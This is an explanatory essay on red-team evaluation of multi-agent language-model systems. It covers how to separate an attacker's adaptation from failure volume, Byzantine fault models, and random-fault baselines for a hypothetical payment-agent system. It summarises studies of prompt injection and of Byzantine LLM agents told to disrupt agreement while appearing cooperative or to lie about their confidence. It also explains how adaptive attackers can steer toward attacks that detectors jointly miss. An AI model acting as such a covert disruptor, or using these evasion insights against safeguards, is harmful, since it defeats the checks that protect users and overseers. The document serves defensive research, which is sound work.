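# Telling an attacker's adaptation apart from the number of failures in red-team tests of multi-agent AI systems

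## What does it mean to say that adaptation caused the harm?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages and use tools to complete a shared task. Each agent is usually a large language model with a role, such as planning or checking, and tools, such as a database or a payment service. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of these systems, requires a multi-agent system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same underlying model.

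Red-teaming means attacking a system, usually before release, to find out how it fails. A red team runs the system many times and counts how often harm results. A run is one execution on one task, from start to recorded outcome, and the runs under one experimental condition form an arm. The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals, or of runs, that count as successes under a stated rule. A high rate shows that the system can fail, but not why. The attacker may have watched how the system responded and adjusted. Or more things may have gone wrong than the system could handle, in which case that many failures from any source would have done similar damage.

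Published evaluations rarely settle this kind of question. Yang and colleagues audited 44 of them and found that they often demonstrate a failure without isolating its cause. The audit concerned interaction between agents rather than learning by an attacker, but in both cases isolating the cause requires a comparison arm without it, which these evaluations lack. Of 21 works testing attacks that also exist against a single agent, only six ran the single-agent comparison. The 13 works that computed an attack success rate did not all count the same event, so a rate of 60% may mean different things in different benchmarks.

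### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms for how problems spread through a system. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because one component's failure acts as a fault on the next component that relies on it. Many chains stop early because the system overwrites the bad value or never uses it, or because a spare component covers for the broken one.

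In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious external fault. It usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. So a message lost by accident and a message forged by an attacker enter the same chain and can end in the same failure. They differ in how the fault was selected, which we can't determine from the final outcome.

Experimenters use the common chain by introducing disturbances themselves, such as dropped or altered messages, which are called injected faults. An injected fault counts as an applied fault only if trace records show that it reached its target, because a scheduled alteration may never happen. Failure volume is the number of faults, attempts or corrupted agents a system faced, regardless of the strategy behind them.

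### A payment system under attack

Suppose a company uses five agents to pay its suppliers: a planner, three workers and a checker. One run settles ten invoices. For each invoice, the planner sends all three workers a single instruction naming the supplier and the account. Each worker examines the invoice and proposes a payment. The checker compares the proposals and releases the money if at least two agree and nothing else looks wrong. An invoice takes about ten messages, so a run takes about 100.

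An attacker may alter at most ten of those messages, a limit called the attacker's budget. The attacker cannot create a Byzantine agent, which means taking over an agent and making it send anything to anyone. Harm means the run contains at least one unauthorised payment, one whose payee or amount does not match a list of approved invoices kept outside the system.

Suppose that harm occurs in 1% of runs without an attacker and in 25% of runs with one. (These figures, like the others for this system, are invented.) Two explanations fit this increase equally well. One is that the attacker saw the checker refuse the first few altered payments, worked out what had given them away, and changed the later ones. The other is that the attacker altered ten messages, and some could get past the checker whoever chose them. Ten tries succeed more often than one even if the attacker learns nothing from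 one try to the next.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" adds to the confusion because two research communities use it differently. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection (hiding instructions in data that an agent reads), distinguishes the two uses in a footnote. In machine learning, an adaptive attacker has usually meant one that knows the defence. In computer security, it has meant one that refines its attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. *PIPETTE* calls the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

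Knowing the defence in advance and learning during the run are separate properties. An attacker who has read the checker's rules and writes all ten alterations before the run knows the defence but learns nothing from the target's responses. Another may start with no knowledge of the defence and improve after every refusal. From here on, "adaptive" describes only an attacker that chooses its next action based on how the target has behaved so far. An attacker with advance knowledge of the defence is "defence-aware", whether or not it also learns.

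Even with clear definitions, a comparison of "static" with "adaptive" attacks can mix the effect of feedback with the effect of extra attempts. In the experiments that motivate *PIPETTE*, the static attack gets one attempt per task, while the two iterative-adaptive attacks get 250 and 248. He and colleagues chose this design to stress-test defences as hard as they could. It is poorly suited to estimating how much feedback contributes, because the attackers with feedback also had roughly 250 times as many tries.

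### The attacker as a rule

A precise definition starts by treating an attacker as a rule. Write a for an action, such as altering a particular message in a particular way, and o for what the attacker then observes. Before step t the attacker's history is

h(t) = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

and the attacker is a function π that turns each history into a next action, or into a probability distribution over next actions. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, use the same construction for problems such as placing sensors that may turn out to be broken. Their "policy" maps the observations so far to the next choice, a budget k caps the number of choices, and the score is an expected value. Only the notation carries over safely. A sensor in their model is working or broken from the outset and the policy merely finds out which, whereas a multi-agent system changes in reaction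 to what the attacker does.

Under this definition, a fixed strategy is a rule that has a goal but ignores the observations, so it would make the same ten alterations whatever the checker did. A random-fault source also ignores the observations, but it has no goal and draws faults from a stated probability distribution. An adaptive attacker is a rule whose choices change with the observations.

The adaptation effect is then the difference in expected harm between an adaptive attacker A and a comparable attacker N without feedback, at the same budget b:

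adaptation effect = E[harm | A, b] − E[harm | N, b]

The expectation averages over tasks and over the randomness of both the system and the attacker, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. "Comparable" means N has the same goal, the same prior knowledge and the same kinds of action available. If N is also worse at writing forged invoices, the difference reflects the effect of writing skill as well as feedback.

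Studies define "the same budget" differently. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for prompt injection, rejects equal numbers of attempts as unfair because attackers use different amounts of compute per attempt. Its main comparison gives all attackers equal compute, counting any one-time training. In *Red-TTT* (2026), where an attacking model updates itself on the responses of a single target model, the budget is the number of attack texts generated, and the computation for the updates is not counted. In every configuration, the updating attacker beat a frozen copy that sampled the same number of texts without learning. This is fairly good evidence of an adaptation effect per generated text, but it doesn't establish whether the advantage would hold at equal compute, though the updates reportedly take little computation. In the payment system, the budget is ten altered messages,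 so a claim about adaptation there applies only to that budget.

A similar quantity in optimisation theory is the adaptivity gap. According to Barak and Talgam-Cohen's *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026), Dean, Goemans and Vondrák introduced it as the worst-case ratio between the best adaptive policy and the best non-adaptive one. The ratio cannot fall below 1 because, as *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out, non-adaptive policies are a special case of adaptive ones, in which the policy ignores what it sees. The adaptation effect can be negative, because it compares two actual attackers, neither of them optimal, and an attacker that misreads the checker's refusals can do worse than one that never saw them. Because the effect is a difference rather than a ratio, it also shows how many more runs end in harm. A rise in harm from 1% to 2% of runs doubles the rate but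 adds one harmful run per hundred, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a smaller ratio but adds twenty.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen also treat feedback as a matter of degree. They study how to pack items of uncertain size into a knapsack when an overflow forfeits everything. A single look at how full the knapsack is can raise the best expected value by a factor of up to about 1.69. With unlimited looks, the largest possible factor is between 2 and 8.47. These numbers don't apply to payment agents, but they make it plausible that an attacker could get much of the benefit of adapting from very little feedback.

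The value of feedback depends on what the attacker already knows. Golovin and Krause note that if the state of every item is known in advance, choosing adaptively brings no benefit. This links the two meanings of "adaptive", because the better a defence-aware attacker can predict the system, the less it can learn from feedback and the smaller its adaptation effect. Such an attacker may be extremely dangerous and still have an adaptation effect near zero.

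### Splitting the harm into steps

With four arms, an experimenter can write the harm under an adaptive attacker as a sum of steps. Let H₀ be expected harm in clean runs, H_R under random faults, H_F under a fixed strategy and H_A under the adaptive attacker. Then

H_A = H₀ + (H_R − H₀) + (H_F − H_R) + (H_A − H_F)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. For the payment system it might look like this:

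| Arm | The ten alterations | Runs with harm | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 1% | |
| Random faults | Random messages, random changes | 4% | +3 points |
| Fixed strategy | Aimed at the planner's instructions, wording settled beforehand | 15% | +11 points |
| Adaptive attacker | Aimed at the planner's instructions, wording revised after each response | 25% | +10 points |

Multi-agent systems can fail even without an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of error cascades, describes how agents reinforce one another's mistakes, and cites an analysis of more than 1,600 recorded runs that sorted such breakdowns into 14 failure modes. Tests therefore need a clean control. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), every attacked task has a twin with the unauthorised content removed, and every defence faces the same attack. This design measures the total difference in failures between clean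 and attacked runs, but it cannot divide that difference among its causes, and it does not include adaptive attackers.

The difference in harm between clean runs and random faults is the effect of disturbance alone. Ten random alterations across 100 messages change, on average, one of the ten planner instructions, and most accidental changes to an instruction will not produce an account that can receive money. The difference between random faults and a fixed strategy is the effect of having a goal and a plan. Only the difference between the fixed strategy and the adaptive attacker could be the effect of adaptation, and only if the fixed strategy is a fair match for the adaptive one.

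The sum is exact whichever baselines are used, but the size of each step depends on them. Replacing the fixed strategy with a better-prepared one that causes harm in 22% of runs would shrink the last step from 10 points to 3, even though the adaptive attacker hasn't changed. Similarly, the lower boundary would move if the random faults swapped one valid account number for another instead of scrambling text. Each step is therefore a difference between two particular arms, and a report that "adaptation added 10 points" is incomplete without the baseline.

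Work on attacks against single models shows how much preparation can achieve before feedback arrives. In *RedDarwin* (2026), coding agents attack with a set of skills evolved beforehand, and each attacker may call the target at most ten times per goal. Against two of the target models, the success rate on the first call was already higher than any rival method reached with all ten. Feedback during the test cannot explain success on the first call. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) makes a division much like the telescoping sum, for an attacker choosing from a fixed library under a limited number of attempts. Past success rates gave the attacker a strong start, and matching attacks to the particular request helped in a different way. As theory would predict, online feedback helped by correcting the rankings when the target or its defence had changed since the past rates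 were collected.

### Why the cause matters for defence

Engineers usually handle faults with redundancy, which relies on the redundant parts failing independently. Suppose each of the three workers independently proposes the same wrong payment for 10% of invoices. At least two of them then err on the same invoice with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, so the vote prevents most of the wrong payments. If the 10% comes from a bad instruction that all three received, they all err on the same invoices, and the vote prevents none of the wrong payments. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause "related faults" and the failures caused by similar errors "common-mode failures".

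Failures in multi-agent systems commonly share causes even without an attacker. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, note that copies of a final agent cannot mask an error that all of them receive from an earlier stage, and that agents built on different models still tend to share prompts, evidence and training data. A voting system also can be no more reliable than the component that counts the votes. They had three models extract hazard statements from chemical safety pages. On pages with several statements, the models failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, and the majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected against the worst model without clearly improving on the best, but the evidence is thin because the study covered only nine substances. A theorem in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that as the number of voters grows,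 the failure rate of a majority vote falls only as far as the probability of the failures they share.

An attacker can look for what the components share. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the internet's 13 root name servers as an example. A fire or hardware fault at one site hardly changes the chance of one at the other twelve, so accidents will practically never disable all 13. If each server needs a different password, breaking into all of them takes 13 times the work. But if the same software defect opens a back door in every server, the extra servers add almost no work for the attacker.

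They also give a formula that shows where adaptation enters. Let two detectors, A and B, miss an attack x with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), let P(x) be the frequency of that attack, and let Q_A and Q_B be the average miss rates. If the detectors fail independently on any given attack, then

P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is large when the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will jointly miss 1% if the covariance is zero, and 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. The covariance and the miss rates hold for one particular mix of attacks, P(x), and Littlewood and Strigini observe that attackers control this mix. An attacker that learns from refusals can shift its attempts towards the attacks that both detectors miss, which raises the joint miss rate towards 100% with no change in either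 detector. If the vote in the payment system performs well against random faults, that result applies to a mix of faults that an adaptive attacker has good reason to abandon.

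## What do Byzantine fault models say about adaptation?

A vote that works against one mix of faults may fail once an attacker changes the mix. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers cooperate, ran into this problem decades ago. They responded by treating every faulty component as Byzantine, which means assuming nothing about how it behaves, and limiting only the number of faulty components. In a multi-agent system, the components are the agents.

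### From crashes to arbitrary behaviour

Fault models can be ordered so that each class contains the classes before it. The definitions below follow *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993), and the last column applies them to one worker in the payment system.

| Fault class | What the faulty agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Stop, and alert the others | The worker reports that it is shutting down |
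| Crash | Halt or lose its internal state | The worker falls silent |
| Omission | Miss a deadline or fail to start a task | The worker proposes payments for eight of ten invoices |
| Timing | Finish too early, too late or never | A proposal arrives after the checker has decided |
| Incorrect computation | Give a wrong result, the same to everyone | The worker misreads an account number |
| Byzantine | Anything | The worker tells the checker one thing and the planner another |

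A system that tolerates f Byzantine agents therefore tolerates f crashed ones, but the reverse does not hold.

Motive plays no part in this ladder. According to Barborak and colleagues, the Byzantine problem arose in the design of an aircraft control system. The engineers could ignore a clock fault only if they could prove it was sufficiently improbable, so they assumed nothing about how a broken clock behaves. A Byzantine agent may be an attacker that learns or a machine that has broken in an awkward way, so calling an experimental arm "Byzantine" leaves open whether anything in it adapts.

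### Three generals and one traitor

What makes Byzantine faults so hard to tolerate is that a faulty agent can send conflicting messages to different peers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a commander who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of these generals may be traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
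2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

Messages arrive intact and the receiver knows who sent them, but nobody can prove to a third party what a message contained.

Suppose a loyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". By condition 2, Lieutenant 1 must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who loyally reports having received "retreat". Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the "retreat" order. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which breaks condition 1. No rule can therefore protect three generals from one traitor. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments of this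 kind often mislead, and they refer readers to the rigorous proof in Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Before that paper, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

The general bound follows from the fact that three generals cannot survive one traitor. If some method let 3f generals survive f traitors, three generals could survive one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals. The traitor would control only f simulated generals, which the method can handle. No such method can exist, so n generals can survive f traitors only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

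Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander sent, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three values and so make the same decision. If signatures can't be forged, lieutenants can no longer misreport the order, and Lamport and colleagues show that the problem can then be solved for any number of traitors.

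The payment system has five agents, so in principle it could run a protocol that survives one Byzantine agent. The protection would be limited, because the protocol guarantees agreement, and workers who have all received the same altered instruction already agree. The protocol's limit is also expressed in agents, whereas this attacker's budget is expressed in messages. Barborak and colleagues describe a standard convention that treats a bad link as the corruption of one of the two parties it connects. Under that convention, ten alterations to the planner's instructions count as one Byzantine agent. One altered instruction and one altered proposal from a worker count as two, which is more than a five-agent system can tolerate.

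### Choosing the agents and watching the run

Two further distinctions show where adaptation can enter. The first is when the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt. In static corruption the attacker chooses them before the run, while in adaptive corruption the attacker chooses them during the run, based on what has happened so far, up to the same total of f.

In an invented example, a system of 100 agents draws five at random to approve each payment by majority vote, and an attacker can take over up to ten agents. If the attacker must choose its ten before the draw, it controls a majority of the five about 0.7% of the time. If it can choose after the draw, it can take over three of the five and always control the majority. The attacker corrupts no more agents in the second case, so the whole difference comes from when it chooses them.

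Adaptive corruption gives an attacker no advantage against a deterministic protocol that tolerates the corruption of any f agents. A static attacker could control the same agents from the start and have each one behave honestly until the adaptive attacker would have corrupted it. This holds only if the attacker never corrupts more than f agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the number of compromised agents in a deployed system can grow as one infects another, whereas the standard model fixes it.

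The other distinction is whether the attacker's actions depend on what it has observed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies a player that repeatedly chooses an action and an adversary that sets the loss for each action. The loss in round t is a function of all the player's actions so far, ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). An oblivious adversary uses only functions that depend on the current action xₜ, while an adaptive adversary can also use functions that depend on earlier actions. In this formulation, even an adaptive adversary fixes all its functions before the game begins, because each function takes the player's earlier actions as input. An attack prompt written before a run can therefore still produce an adaptive attacker if it tells the attacker how to respond to what it sees.

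Arora and colleagues also show that a standard performance measure can miss the damage adaptation does. Suppose the player's first action is y with probability p. The adversary sets the loss to 0 in the first round. In every later round, it sets the loss to 1 if the first action was y and to 0 otherwise. Over T rounds the player's expected loss is about pT, although playing any other action throughout would have led to no loss. The usual measure, regret, compares the player's loss with the loss from other actions if the adversary had still reacted to the original ones. Regret is zero here because no later action changes the loss. Their alternative, policy regret, lets the adversary react to the alternative actions, and it is about pT. If a red team records an attack on one defence and replays it to judge another, its test has the same flaw as regret, because a live attacker would have reacted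 to the new defence.

Arora and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every adversary with unlimited memory. If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, the player can achieve slower growth by repeating each action over blocks of more than m rounds.

### What a guarantee covers and what a test samples

A Byzantine guarantee has the following form, where G is the property the protocol protects, such as agreement among the honest agents:

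for every set of at most f agents, and for every behaviour of those agents, G holds.

However an adaptive attacker chooses its actions, in any given run it produces some sequence of them, and "every behaviour" already includes that sequence. Lamport and colleagues require their algorithm to work "regardless of what the traitors do". If harm means a violation of G, then expected harm is zero under random faults, a fixed strategy and an adaptive attacker alike, so the adaptation effect is zero too. A positive adaptation effect in such a system would mean that a condition of the guarantee had failed, or that the harm was something other than a violation of G. (Protocols that use chance, like the random draw above, usually come with a probability instead of a certainty, and often with limits on what the attacker can see or predict.)

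Sampling behaviours cannot establish a statement of this form. A Byzantine agent that announces a whole number from 0 to 50 in each of 50 rounds has about 10⁸⁵ possible sequences if it must send everyone the same number, and about 10⁶⁸³ if it can send a different number to each of eight peers. These counts exclude any words it adds. One failure within the stated conditions refutes a claim of tolerance, but success against a handful of behaviours shows nothing about the untried ones, which an adaptive attacker is likely to look for.

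The guarantee also depends on the honest agents carrying out the algorithm exactly, and a prompt cannot ensure that a language model will. The 2026 survey argues that classical guarantees do not carry over to language-model agents because their outputs are random and their reasoning is opaque. This is only half right, because the theory allows faulty agents to be random and opaque.

### Experiments with language-model agents

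In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Honest agents start from random values, and in each round every agent sends all the others a proposal and a justification. A run succeeds if at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop within 50 rounds and the honest agents then all hold the same value, which one of them started with. Without Byzantine agents, groups of 4, 8 and 16 succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Runs with Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded 67.4% of the time.

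Berdoz and colleagues then placed one to four Byzantine agents beside eight honest ones and ran each setting 25 times. The Byzantine agents were language models instructed to disrupt agreement while appearing cooperative. They saw a summary of earlier rounds, so they could adapt, but they had to send everyone the same message. One Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse. Most failed runs timed out, and the agents rarely agreed on a corrupted value.

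Part of this fragility comes from the setup. With four Byzantine agents among twelve, stopping takes eight votes, so if the four refuse, one hesitant honest agent can block the group. Mentioning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might be present also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even when there were none. Comparing attacked runs with a clean arm that lacked this warning would therefore overstate the attackers' damage by about 16 points.

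In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, a fixed number of rounds and no vote on stopping. The classical bound allows seven Byzantine agents in this setup (22 ≥ 3 × 7 + 1), but consensus often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten-trial tests, success fell from 90% with no Byzantine agents to 0% with two. Such small samples are noisy, and in another set the success rate with two Byzantine agents was 40%, 70% and 20% for runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. The failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a correct algorithm exists but not that a group of prompted models will behave like one.

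Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter: with B Byzantine agents, each honest agent discards the B lowest and B highest proposals before making its own. Success rose to about 100% and stayed there beyond seven Byzantine agents, where no algorithm can guarantee agreement. They attribute this to a weak adversary. The Byzantine agents were told to push values towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and did not know that the filter existed. They note that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it. The filter also raised success from 60% to 100% in ten trials with no Byzantine agents, so some of its benefit comes from helping honest agents to converge.

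*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more optimistic result. Six of the seven connected agents were "malicious", yet the group answered seven to nine of ten arithmetic questions correctly, depending on the layout. But this apparent tolerance largely tracks how often the "attackers" gave the right answer. They were simply a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same helpful prompt as the one honest agent. On the arithmetic questions, 63% to 71% of all the agents' answers were correct before any discussion, so the malicious agents must have been right at least 57% of the time, even if the honest agent was always right. On ten safety questions, only 23% to 34% of the initial answers were correct, and the group got three or fewer right in four of the seven layouts.

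Zheng and colleagues also built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, which reads confidence from a model's internal states, the group answered every question correctly although only one agent in seven started out right. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish "faulty" Byzantine agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, from "adversarial" ones, which break it. They retested Zheng's method with four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary, which gave a weak model's answers and lied about its confidence by always claiming to be fully confident. On 30 commonsense questions in a fully connected network, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Their own method, in which each agent scores the messages it receives, held accuracy at 69.5%. They acknowledge that they too tested only one adversarial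 behaviour.

### Why the results disagree

The tasks differ because an honest agent can check the answer to an arithmetic question by working it out again, but has little basis for rejecting a bad proposal in the agreement game, where no number is better than another. The studies also measure failure differently. Berdoz and colleagues count a run as a failure if one honest agent holds out, while Zheng and colleagues require only a correct group answer. No study varies these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. The best evidence is for the attacker's strength, because Lee and colleagues kept the confidence-weighting idea, replaced honest mistakes with a lie, and saw accuracy collapse. But they also changed the models and the questions.

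The effect of adaptation is easier to isolate in experiments that hold the number of corrupted agents constant. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed one insider among three honest agents, which just satisfies the classical bound. They compared an insider that took random positions, one that always moved as far as possible from the honest average, several language models and a policy trained to persuade. The trained insider did the most damage, cutting the consensus rate from 46% to 14%. In debates over exam questions, it lowered accuracy from 69% to 25%, compared with 43% under the strongest earlier attack. The number of corrupted agents was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences. Adaptation is only one possible explanation, because the trained insider had also learned from transcripts of its targets beforehand, and most of the insiders it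 outperformed also reacted to what they saw.

A system can also do well far outside the bound. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrupted three of five debating agents and had them collude on a wrong answer. This changed the outcome on only 28.30% of the tasks that the group had answered correctly without an attack. The three colluders would have won any simple majority vote, but in *MADBench* a separate model reads the agents' reasoning before it decides. *MADBench* also includes agents that send conflicting messages to different peers. None of the other experiments described here tests this behaviour, although the 3f + 1 bound depends on it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) allows conflicting messages in its threat model, but its simulated agents only insert advertisements, alter numbers and give dishonest scores. On one example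 question with eight honest evaluators, its system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators and a corrupted answer with seven.

### What a study must state about a Byzantine arm

"Six of seven agents were Byzantine" describes failure volume and little else. To interpret such an arm, a reader also needs to know:

- whether the attacker picked those agents before or during the run, and on what basis, since some positions do more damage than others;
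- whether they could send conflicting messages, stay silent, forge a sender's identity or coordinate with one another;
- what they could observe, how far back they remembered, and whether they knew the defence;
- which behaviours the experimenters actually ran, and whether the agents were trying to cause harm at all;
- what counted as success, including any stopping rule, and how often the system succeeded with no Byzantine agents and the same prompts.

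Comparing two Byzantine arms that differ only in what the agents can observe during the run would measure an adaptation effect. If the arms also differ in the number of agents, their knowledge of the defence or their skill at persuasion, the gap between their results could come from any of these.

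## How is a fair random-fault baseline built?

A random-fault baseline needs a stated probability for every fault that could occur, which a Byzantine fault model doesn't provide because it limits only how many agents may be faulty. Most of the rules for building a fair baseline come from engineers' decades of experience deliberately injecting faults into computers.

### The parts of a fault-injection experiment

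Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed testing fault-tolerant computers by injecting physical faults into a prototype. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such an experiment by four sets:

- F, the faults to inject;
- A, the activity of the system during the test, also called the workload;
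- R, the readouts, meaning whatever the experimenter records about each run;
- M, the measures calculated from the other three.

In the payment system, F might contain every possible way to alter a message, and A might contain the batches of ten invoices. R would include the messages and the released payments, and M would be the share of runs with an unauthorised payment.

The workload matters because a fault does nothing until the system uses the faulty part. If a random fault corrupts a supplier's postal address and no agent reads the address, the run doesn't test how well the agents handle errors. Arlat and colleagues call such an experiment non-significant when the aim is to measure error handling. To limit bias, they recommend sampling both faults and workload from what engineers expect the system to meet in operation.

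The random-fault and attack arms must be scored on the same outcome. For example, a lost planner instruction leaves an invoice unpaid, which is a failure but not an unauthorised payment. If the random-fault arm is scored on failed tasks and the attack arm on unauthorised payments, the difference between the two scores is meaningless.

The traditional measure is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault that has occurred. An experimenter estimates it by injecting n faults and dividing the number handled correctly by n. Calculating the risk of failure also requires the fault rate. A system that handles 90% of faults and has one fault a year fails less often than one that handles 99% and has one a day.

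### How coverage percentages mislead

Coverage is also a poor way to compare two systems. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) show this with a program that runs for 8 processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory. Flipping one bit in one cycle gives 8 × 16 = 128 possible faults, of which 48 spoil the output, so coverage is 1 − 48/128, or 62.5%. They then added four instructions that do nothing, which raised the number of possible faults to 192 and coverage to 75%, although the same 48 faults still spoil the output.

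The same thing happened with a real protection method when Schirmeier and colleagues hardened a test program with checksums and duplicate data. Coverage rose from 87.07% to 98.76%, but the number of possible faults that caused a failure also rose more than fivefold, because the hardened program ran about 32 times as long and faults had far more opportunities to occur. They recommend comparing absolute failure counts. If an experimenter samples N of w possible faults and sees F failures, the estimated total number of failures is w × F/N.

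Multi-agent systems can dilute faults in the same way. Suppose a redesign of the payment system adds 100 harmless acknowledgements to each run of 100 messages. Ten random alterations per run then hit half as many planner instructions on average, so harm falls although the checker is no better. If each message has a fixed probability of being altered, the longer run has about 20 alterations and the planner's instructions are as exposed as before. An attacker that targets the instructions can ignore the added messages. A comparison of two designs under random faults therefore has to state whether it fixes the number of faults per run or the probability of a fault per message.

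### Repeated clean runs

Fault-injection studies use a "golden run", an execution without faults, as the reference for correct behaviour. Schirmeier and colleagues assume a machine that repeats a run exactly, so one golden run is enough and any change in the output comes from the fault. Agents built on language models may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so their reference has to be a success rate estimated from many fault-free runs.

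Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without faults and 15 to 25 times with them, 6,814 executions in total. Each fault flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers a model learns in training, and stayed in place for the whole run. On a benchmark of smart-home commands, exactly correct answers fell from 75.6% without faults to 71.4% with them. The faults therefore added 4.2 points to the failure rate, but without the fault-free runs, a reader might blame them for the full 28.6%.

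Some studies try to exclude ordinary failures by counting only tasks that the system has already solved in a clean run. But one success is weak evidence that the system solves a task reliably. If a task succeeds in 80% of clean runs, a later run with a harmless fault will still fail 20% of the time, and the study will record those failures as damage. Studies can correct for this by applying the same procedure to pairs of clean runs and measuring how much "damage" appears without any fault.

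This check would help interpret a result from Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. They delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, and runs took 59.2 seconds longer on average. They interpret this as a small disturbance that cascades through later steps. But the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs account for much of the average increase, and some of these might have been long without the delay.

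### Building the baseline step by step

The experimenter first lists every place the attacker could reach, and no others. For the payment system, this includes the roughly 100 messages in a run but not the list of approved invoices, which the attacker can't reach. Leaving out places because they are awkward can distort the comparison. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of communication faults in multi-agent systems, excludes the message that assigns the initial task from its faults, because losing it can prevent the agents from starting work. That is sensible for studying how agents cooperate, but if an attacker could alter this message, the random faults must be able to hit it too.

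The next step is to choose a probability distribution over the place, time, type and severity of the faults. Let x be a complete description of one fault, P(x) the probability of drawing it, and h(x) the probability of harm when it occurs. With one fault per run, expected harm under random faults is

H_R = Σ P(x) h(x)

With ten faults per run, x describes the whole set of ten. The system determines h, but the experimenter chooses P, so two laboratories can test the same system correctly and report very different values of H_R.

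A "uniform" distribution of random faults can mean different things. If every message in the payment system is equally likely to be altered, ten alterations change one planner instruction on average, and about a third of runs change none. If the experimenter first picks one of, say, four kinds of message at random and then a message of that kind, the average rises to 2.5. The experimenter also has to decide whether random changes scramble account numbers or replace them with valid ones. Running both versions and reporting both results is a sensible precaution.

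Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, offers a practical format for stating such choices, called a fault profile. Each profile gives the probability that a tool call fails and the mix of fault types:

| Profile | Failure rate per tool call | Mix of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 7.5% | Timeouts 40%, slow responses 30%, empty responses 30% |
| Medium | 17.5% | Timeouts 25%, temporary rate limits 25%, partial responses 20%, changed data formats 15%, stale data 15% |
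| Heavy | 27.5% | Changed data formats 20%, cascading failures 20%, and timeouts, connection resets, permanent rate limits and partial responses at 15% each |

The rate and the mix change together, so a difference between the light and heavy profiles could come from either. The rates are also presets rather than measurements from a deployed service. Gupta tested fault types separately at the medium level and concluded that rate limits do the most damage, but that conclusion rests on 5 failures in 80 runs, compared with 3 in 80 for the mixed profile.

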